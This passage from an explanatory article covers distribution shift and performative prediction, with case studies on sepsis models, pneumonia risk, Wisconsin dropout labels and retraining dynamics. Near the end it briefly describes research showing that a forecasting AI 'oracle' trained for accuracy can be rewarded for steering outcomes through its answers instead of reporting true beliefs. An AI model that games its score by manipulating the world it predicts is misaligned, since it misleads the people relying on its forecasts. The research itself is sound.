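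Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on US census data from 2024. They trained logistic regressions on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested the models on Texans. Training included a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer of the 711 columns in use. The accuracies below weight the two income groups equally.

| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
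|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

From about 100 columns upwards, the models score almost the same in California, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. The top scorer in California used about 449 columns and would have scored only about half a point below the best model in Texas. But it beat the densest model in California by just a tenth of a point, less than the variation between random splits of the data, so a developer could easily have chosen the densest one. The experiment covers one task and one pair of states, and it doesn't verify the theorem's condition. Some of the fall may also have occurred because the researchers filled the columns for categories found only in California with zeros in the Texas data.

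### Programs unlike any in training

Outsiders rarely know what was in a large language model's training data, so Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (*Beyond the Training Distribution*, 2026) trained their own transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a small artificial programming language. They listed every arithmetic program with up to six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. The model received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that reproduced them. Because they had the complete list, they could measure how far any test program lay from the training programs, in its structure and in the curve it produced.

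In one experiment, training and test programs came from the same range but with different frequencies. Choosing training programs for variety in both structure and behaviour raised the share solved at the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. In another experiment, the models trained on programs from the central 80% of the range and were tested on programs from the outlying 20%, where p(x) is zero and reweighting is useless. When the outlying programs were new in structure, performance fell by more than 30%. More computing power helped, but each doubling added only about the same amount.

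These models were trained only on arithmetic programs, so we can't assume the result applies to GPT-6 Astra, which handled unfamiliar games after training on vastly more varied material. But the result suggests one reason for the difference, which is that fewer situations fall outside a very broad training distribution.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic could have affected the results.

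The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. It measures discrimination, and random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. They also found poor calibration, meaning the stated risks didn't match the observed rates. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

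Much of the gap between Epic's accuracy claims and the Michigan team's results comes from how each defined the onset of sepsis, rather than from a failure to transfer. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined onset differently. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is good evidence that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so it predicts sepsis well under Epic's definition but is a poor basis for an early warning.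 The order works much like a shortcut, though one created by the choice of target.

Distribution shift could play a larger part in the results from other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Differences in study design may explain part of that range.

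Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have worked badly. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis.

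All four systems had tuned the model locally, so the study can't show how well the model transfers without tuning. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Models that age

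A model can lose accuracy without moving anywhere. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather. For each of the 128 pairs they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. They trained the model on a year of data ending on a random date, then compared its error some time later with its error at the start:

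E_rel = (mean squared error after a delay) / (mean squared error at deployment)

They report that performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs. Sometimes the error rose gradually. Sometimes it stayed low for a long period and then rose sharply, or the typical error changed little while the worst errors grew much larger. Degradation also depended on the type of model. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after performing well for a year, while a linear model remained accurate.

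The 91% figure is less reliable than it seems. Vela and colleagues don't say how they decided that a pair had degraded, so the count may include pairs whose error rose only slightly. The 32 datasets include 15 for airports and 11 for shares, so they are far from 32 independent tests. All the models predicted numbers from tables or time series, so the figure shouldn't be applied to image classifiers or language models.

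Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and concluded that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing. But a fixed model has the same expected error on the same distribution, whatever the date, so a lasting rise in that error means that the distribution has changed. Their results do show that the change can be too subtle to notice in a plot of the outcome, and that one model may stay accurate under a drift that makes another fail.

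Monitoring a model's input data is a poor substitute for measuring its errors, but it is often all an operator can do. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the true answers often arrive late or never, and that a shift in the inputs doesn't reveal its effect on the model. The same shift may come from a new mix of customers or from a fault in the data-preparation software, and only the fault needs repair.

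### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

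Waymo's overall safety record is still very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The two findings are compatible, because an average over all miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in a thousand passes a freeway work zone, and that the cars have ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as elsewhere. The fleet's overall crash rate would rise by only 0.9%, and the 82% figure would still round to 82%. The incidents alone can't show whether Waymo's software was trained on too few closures of this kind or failed for some other reason. California didn't need to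 know the cause to narrow the conditions in which the cars may operate, and its order still lets them carry passengers on city streets.

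## What happens when acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

Doctors who see a prediction about a patient may change the treatment, which affects whether the prediction comes true. This is a case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution it is meant to predict. A freeway work zone, by contrast, stays where it is whatever a car's software predicts. When predictions influence treatment, a model can be accurate on every past case and still lead doctors to the wrong decision.

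### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, though on another they led by only about 0.02.

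The project also tried a system that learned readable if-then rules. From one of the datasets, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general, the pattern Lipton later cited. The pattern was medically absurd, but it was real in the data. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. The models had no input recording that care, so its benefit appeared to be a benefit of asthma.

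Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they receive intensive care and 20% die without it. If a share s of them receive it, whatever the severity of their illness, then

risk of death = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

When the hospital collects its data, s is 1 and the risk is 5%. A model that predicts 5% is correct, and a test at any other hospital that treats asthma patients the same way would confirm it. But if doctors take 5% to mean that these patients can safely go home, s falls to 0 and the risk rises to 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 such patients die instead of 50.

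The 5% is correct as the death rate for these patients with the care they usually get. But to decide whom to admit, doctors need to know how often these patients would die at home. The two rates are the same only for patients whose care makes no difference to their survival.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with that, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but people could see the weight and correct it.

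The caution about unnoticed patterns seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new, readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. The neural networks never guided the care of real patients, so it is unknown how much harm they would have done.

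### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes it less likely to come true, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it more likely. The asthma prediction would have been self-defeating, since acting on a forecast of survival would have led to more deaths. People usually use "self-defeating" for warnings that help prevent what they predict.

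*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. The model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously within six hours, and clinicians prevent the drop by giving fluids and a steroid. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital that judges it by accuracy may stop using it even though it was helping to save lives.

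Their self-fulfilling example concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. It is scarce and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. Suppose a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital denies them ECMO, and they die. A model retrained on those years then predicts 0%. Meanwhile ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer treats them with it.

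Both examples are hypothetical, and Balcarcel and colleagues do not estimate how often either problem occurs. But some real scoring systems are meant to be used in the way that makes the ECMO example dangerous. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment may well be the right decision for many of them, but no one can tell whether it was from the deaths that follow.

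This problem remains even if the prediction would have come true anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. In an operative case, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors withdrew treatment. The prediction didn't change whether the patient survived, but nobody can learn from the death whether treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data, and the treated patients may differ from the rest, for example because their doctors saw a hopeful sign that the records omit.

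### Why accuracy after deployment can mislead

Hospitals often monitor a model after deployment by checking whether its predictions are still accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can pass this check. In their simplified setting, patients belong to one of two groups, such as those with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours. Each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, and the outcome either happens or doesn't. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

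They call a model harmful if one group does worse after deployment than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone, but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

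To put invented numbers on this, take 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The model, fitted while everyone was treated, correctly predicts 60% and 40%. With only two possible scores, the AUC is

AUC = ½ × [P(slow | survived) + P(fast | died)]

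Before deployment, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.60. After deployment, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was ½ × (0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.71. The model ranked patients better than before even though 20 more of them died.

More generally, when doctors who used to treat everyone start treating only the group with the better forecast, treatment changes only for the group with the worse forecast. If treatment was helping that group, its survival falls. The survival gap between the groups then widens in the direction the model predicted, so the AUC rises. This can happen even if the treatment works equally well in both groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, including cases where the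 treatment was beneficial on average.

A rising AUC can also be good news, depending on what the model predicts and what doctors did before. The table summarises their results for this simple setting.

| The model predicts | Doctors then treat | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients with the best outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
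| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients with the best outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at highest risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at highest risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The septic shock warning resembles the last row, where a falling AUC means treatment is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain poor results like those of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan. This is only a possibility, since differing definitions of onset already account for much of that gap.

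Checking calibration, by contrast, would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours when only 20% now survive. But a treatment that saved lives would also break the calibration. This is formalised in the second result, a theorem set out in full in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues. Suppose a model is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

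The proof takes a few lines. If the model is calibrated before deployment, its score for each group equals that group's outcome rate at the time. If it is calibrated afterwards, the same score equals the new rate, so the rate has not moved. For each group,

new rate − old rate = (change in share treated) × (effect of treatment)

and the product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. A model that changes patients' outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps them or harms them.

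Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is true for the outcome the model predicts, but using the model can still improve other outcomes. Suppose the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from the patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

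The theorems also leave out much ordinary practice. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, they don't follow a threshold strictly, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so a hospital can't look up its own situation in the table. But the simple setting refutes the general rule that a model with good accuracy after deployment must be safe. The researchers also reviewed guidance from US and European medicines regulators and found that the recommended monitoring centred on predictive performance.

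Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is better, though other changes in care may happen at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, like Balcarcel and colleagues, favour a cluster-randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen clinicians or hospitals access to the model and compares outcomes for all patients in both groups. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

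### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Without a trial, it is hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features it is based on, because an ordinary model always gives the same score to people with the same features (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*). If people with high scores do worse, the reason may be their features or the way others responded to the score, and no one can tell which from the records alone. Records become more informative if the system adds some randomness to its predictions or turns a smoothly varying score into a few distinct labels. Both methods require a record of the predictions.

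In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, absences, family income, race and facts about the school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

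The system sorted students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. However, the scores were badly calibrated and underestimated students' chances of graduating. They were also less accurate for white students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the scores were about 0.35 for white students and 0.6 for the others, so a school that prioritized students strictly by score would have helped white students first.

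The gap here is far too large to be explained mainly by successful warnings, although these would also make scores too pessimistic, as in the septic shock example. Help from schools would have had to raise some students' chances by 45 percentage points, and the study's direct estimate of the effect is far smaller.

To get this estimate, Perdomo and colleagues used the way the system assigned its labels. It added a margin of error, usually about three percentage points, to each student's score. A student whose total came to less than 78.5% got a high-risk label, while one just above that line got a moderate-risk label. Students on either side of the line are almost identical apart from the label, so a sudden jump in graduation rates there is probably due to the label. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. In symbols, it estimates

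τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score + margin = 78.5%]

where Y(high) is 1 if a student would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 otherwise, and Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label. The aim of the system was to make τ positive. A high-risk label was supposed to bring counselling, tutoring or other help, and so to be what Perdomo and colleagues call a "self-negating" prophecy.

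They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate for a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so either label may have had no effect. But the results don't show that the system failed, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk threshold to be included in that estimate, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. An increase of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

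The design is also limited because it compares a stronger warning with a weaker one, rather than with no warning, and covers only students near the cutoff. Students with much lower scores may have benefited more or less. The analysis included only districts that logged into the system at least once a year, but logging in doesn't mean that anyone helped a student.

One plausible explanation for a weak effect, suggested by Perdomo and colleagues, is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to make good use of the labels. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that educators had not been properly trained to respond to the labels, and that some students found them stigmatising.

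Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the simpler one. Both groups had enough room for improvement that a programme raising each student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either. This conclusion assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which the study could not test. Targeting by school also misses struggling students at good schools, but the comparison still shows how a more accurate prediction can fail to produce a better decision.

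The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention the study.

Predictions have worked better when they came with a specific plan of action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where graduation rates rose by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

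### Predicting under a specified intervention

If the trouble is that a prediction silently assumes the old treatment, an obvious remedy is to state the treatment. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for people with features X under whatever care they happened to receive. Prediction under intervention estimates

E[Y(a) | X]

where Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if they received treatment a. For the asthma patients in the invented example, such a model would report two numbers, 5% with intensive care and 20% at home. A doctor could compare them directly. They would also stay correct if the hospital changed how many of these patients it sent to intensive care, whereas the ordinary model's single number would not. The change in policy that causes a concept shift for the ordinary model need not cause one here, as long as the treatments themselves work as before.

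Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, develop the method for heart disease. British doctors already use a model called QRISK to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. A patient choosing what to do needs to know the risk with statins, with a healthier lifestyle and with no change. QRISK and similar models don't provide those answers, and trying to infer them from the model can mislead. In ordinary models, blood-pressure drugs often appear to increase the risk, probably because doctors prescribe them to people who are already in danger. This is the reverse of the asthma error, since here a helpful treatment looks harmful.

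The simplest correction is to take the drug's effect from randomised trials and fix it in the model, while the model learns everything else from patient records. The records must show who took the drug and when they started or stopped. This approach also assumes that the effect carries over from the people in the trials to the patients in question. The trial analysis should account for the same patient features as the model, since an average effect can be wrong for a particular kind of patient. Developers can estimate effects from ordinary records instead, but only if those records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the records themselves.

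Repeated visits can also lead a model to count a drug's benefit twice. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking a drug and returns with a reading of 130. This happens if the model includes the drug's full effect as well as the new reading, which already reflects it. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use 140, the pressure before treatment, but this ignores any change that would have happened without the drug.

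Records and reliable trial results are scarce for diet and exercise, so the researchers work through intermediate factors such as blood pressure. They assume that two interventions with the same effect on blood pressure also have the same effect on the heart through blood pressure. Fixing these effects in advance made the model's predictions less well calibrated. The researchers corrected this by using an ordinary predictive model for a patient's first visit and a causal model for later changes. In records of 4 million UK patients, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

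That figure measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the treatment patients actually had. It can't show whether the predictions for the alternatives are right, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without statins. The study also didn't test whether patients do better when their doctors use the model.

The requirements are hard to meet with the pneumonia data. To estimate the risk for asthma patients treated at home, researchers would need records of such patients. But hospitals had sent most asthma patients to intensive care, and the few exceptions were probably the mildest cases, whose survival would make home treatment look safer than it is. A trial that sent asthma patients home at random would solve the statistical problem but be unethical. The only protection then is a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous and notices that the model implies the opposite.

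Even a sound estimate of what each option would achieve has no effect unless it influences someone's decision. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that recommended the employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers access to the tool, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

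## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

When the world changes, operators often retrain a model on recent data. If the model's predictions helped cause the change, those data partly reflect the model. Retraining may then swing between extremes, lock in an early mistake, or settle on a model that fits the data it produces. Even if that fit is perfect, the model can be the worst one available. The outcome of retraining depends mostly on how strongly the world reacts to the model and whether some data remain outside its influence.

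### Public forecasts that come true

Economists met this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and so change what it predicted. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied that a public election forecast can still come true, and Grunberg and Modigliani made the same argument about price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

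*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the announced forecast p, and the vertical axis shows the outcome that follows, R(p), both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point R(p) = p, and the forecast is correct after everyone has reacted to it. The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but it gives no efficient way to find one, and there may be several.

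Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], for z drawn from D(θ)

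Here z is a case, including its input and its true answer. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, which leads to two different ideas of a good model.

- A *stable* model has the lowest average loss on its own distribution. An operator who retrains it on the data it has produced gets the same model back.
- An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which means that no other model would do better on the distribution that the other model would produce.

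An operator can test for stability by collecting data while the model is in use, retraining on those data, and checking whether the new model does better on them. Optimality is much harder to certify because it depends on how the world would react to models that nobody has deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

### When retraining settles

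Suppose an agency publishes the probability θ that petrol stations will run dry over a holiday weekend. Drivers who hear a high figure fill their tanks early, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The agency's model is the single number θ, and its loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the stations run dry and 0 otherwise.

The agency first announces 0.2, the rate before it published forecasts. Stations then run dry on 30% of such weekends, so retraining gives 0.3. Announcing 0.3 raises the rate to 35%, so the next round gives 0.35, the one after gives 0.375, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4. At 0.4, the announced probability matches the true one, so retraining no longer changes the forecast.

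Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining behaves this well. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or a parameter changes by one unit.
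- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. More curvature means that a small change in the data moves the best model less.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_S, and retraining approaches it:

distance from θ_S after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

The proof compares two starting models. Deploying them produces distributions that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, and retraining on those distributions produces new models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, so all starting points converge to the same model. In the petrol example, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is 0.5, which is why the distance halves each round.

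This basic version assumes that each retraining has unlimited data and finds the best model exactly. Perdomo and colleagues also proved versions for finite samples and for gradual updates. The strong convexity condition is harder to remove. It holds for some simple models, but the loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the models behind most current AI products.

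Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, the loss yθ is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to 0.01θ. If θ is 1, then y is slightly positive, and retraining picks the lowest value allowed, −1. That makes y slightly negative, so retraining moves θ back to 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though deploying it barely changes y.

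### When the world reacts too strongly

Now suppose a navigation app forecasts that θ thousand cars will use a road, and drivers avoid roads with high forecasts, so that 10 − 1.5θ thousand cars turn up (or none, if that number is negative). A forecast of 4 would be stable, because it would be correct and retraining would not change it. But if the app starts with 5, only 2.5 thousand cars come. Retraining changes the forecast to 2.5, which brings 6.25 thousand cars, and a forecast of 6.25 then leaves the road nearly empty. The factor εβ/γ is 1.5, so each forecast is 1.5 times as far from 4 as the one before, until the road alternates between 10,000 cars and none.

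The condition is easier to meet when the model causes only part of the shift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor is proportional to the model's share of the influence. It becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, where α is the remaining share. If half of the traffic data came from a source that the app doesn't affect, the factor would be 0.75 and retraining would settle.

For some reactions, no model is stable under retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is certain to be 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, because each produces the opposite outcome. The curve R(p) jumps over the diagonal, which the 1954 argument ruled out by assuming continuity. Such jumps can plausibly occur whenever people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms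 in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin's dropout labels as a case, although the evidence for a jump there is weak.

Even without jumps, finding a stable model can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the factor is just above 1, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a task for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient method. This is a worst-case result, so particular problems may still be easy.

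Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the operator pick at random from several models. They use "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after each case so that, over time, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Regret(T) is the total shortfall against that best model after T rounds. Without assuming anything about how the world reacts, they prove that if an operator collects the T models such an algorithm produces and deploys one at random each time, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T.

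In the example with the jump, an operator could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Each outcome then occurs equally often, and the average loss is 0.51², or about 0.26. The best fixed forecast on those data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is almost stable. But it is useless as a forecast, because each announcement makes the outcome certain and is always slightly on the wrong side of 0.5.

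### The forecast with the lowest loss can be false

In the petrol example, the stable forecast of 0.4 is true, and its average loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the agency announces 0 instead, the true probability is 0.2 and the average loss is 0.20. In general, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ

so 0 is the optimal forecast, even though it assures drivers that something will never happen when it happens one time in five. It achieves a lower loss because shortages have become rarer and therefore easier to predict.

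Retraining would never lead the agency to a forecast of 0. On the data it collects while announcing 0.4, that forecast would have a loss of 0.4, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4. Its loss falls to 0.20 only after the agency announces it and drivers change their behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. A model can learn the patterns in the current data or steer the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

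In this case steering does some good, since fewer stations run dry. But suppose the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ instead. The stable forecast is then 0.6, and the performative risk is 0.3 − 0.1θ, which is lowest when θ is 1. An agency that minimised its loss would forecast a shortage with certainty, and shortages would then occur on 80% of weekends. A small difference in the starting rate therefore decides whether the same goal of accuracy leads the agency to make shortages more or less common.

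Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that the conflict is normal. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting their true belief, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only true forecast doesn't get the best score. They also prove that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a true one, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations of a simple setting, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

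Their work was motivated by a proposal to make very capable AI safer by building "oracles" that only answer questions. Such a system could still influence the world through its answers, and training it to score well could reward it for doing so. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. Methods that treat the data as given, including repeated retraining, do produce true forecasts when they settle.

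Retraining can settle on a forecast that is accurate but harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw money if the prediction is high. Given the reaction they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. Retraining from any starting point below 60% ends at 10%, and from any point above it ends at 90%. The squared-error loss is 0.09 at both ends, so it does not favor the lower forecast, under which the bank is more likely to survive.

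Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that if forecasts influence only a case's outcome, not its features, an efficient algorithm can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can have the highest possible performative risk. For example, an event's probability might be whatever the forecaster announces. An announcement of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, and retraining does not change it, but its loss of 0.25 is the worst possible, while announcing 0 or 1 would give a loss of zero.

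### Police patrols and the crimes they find

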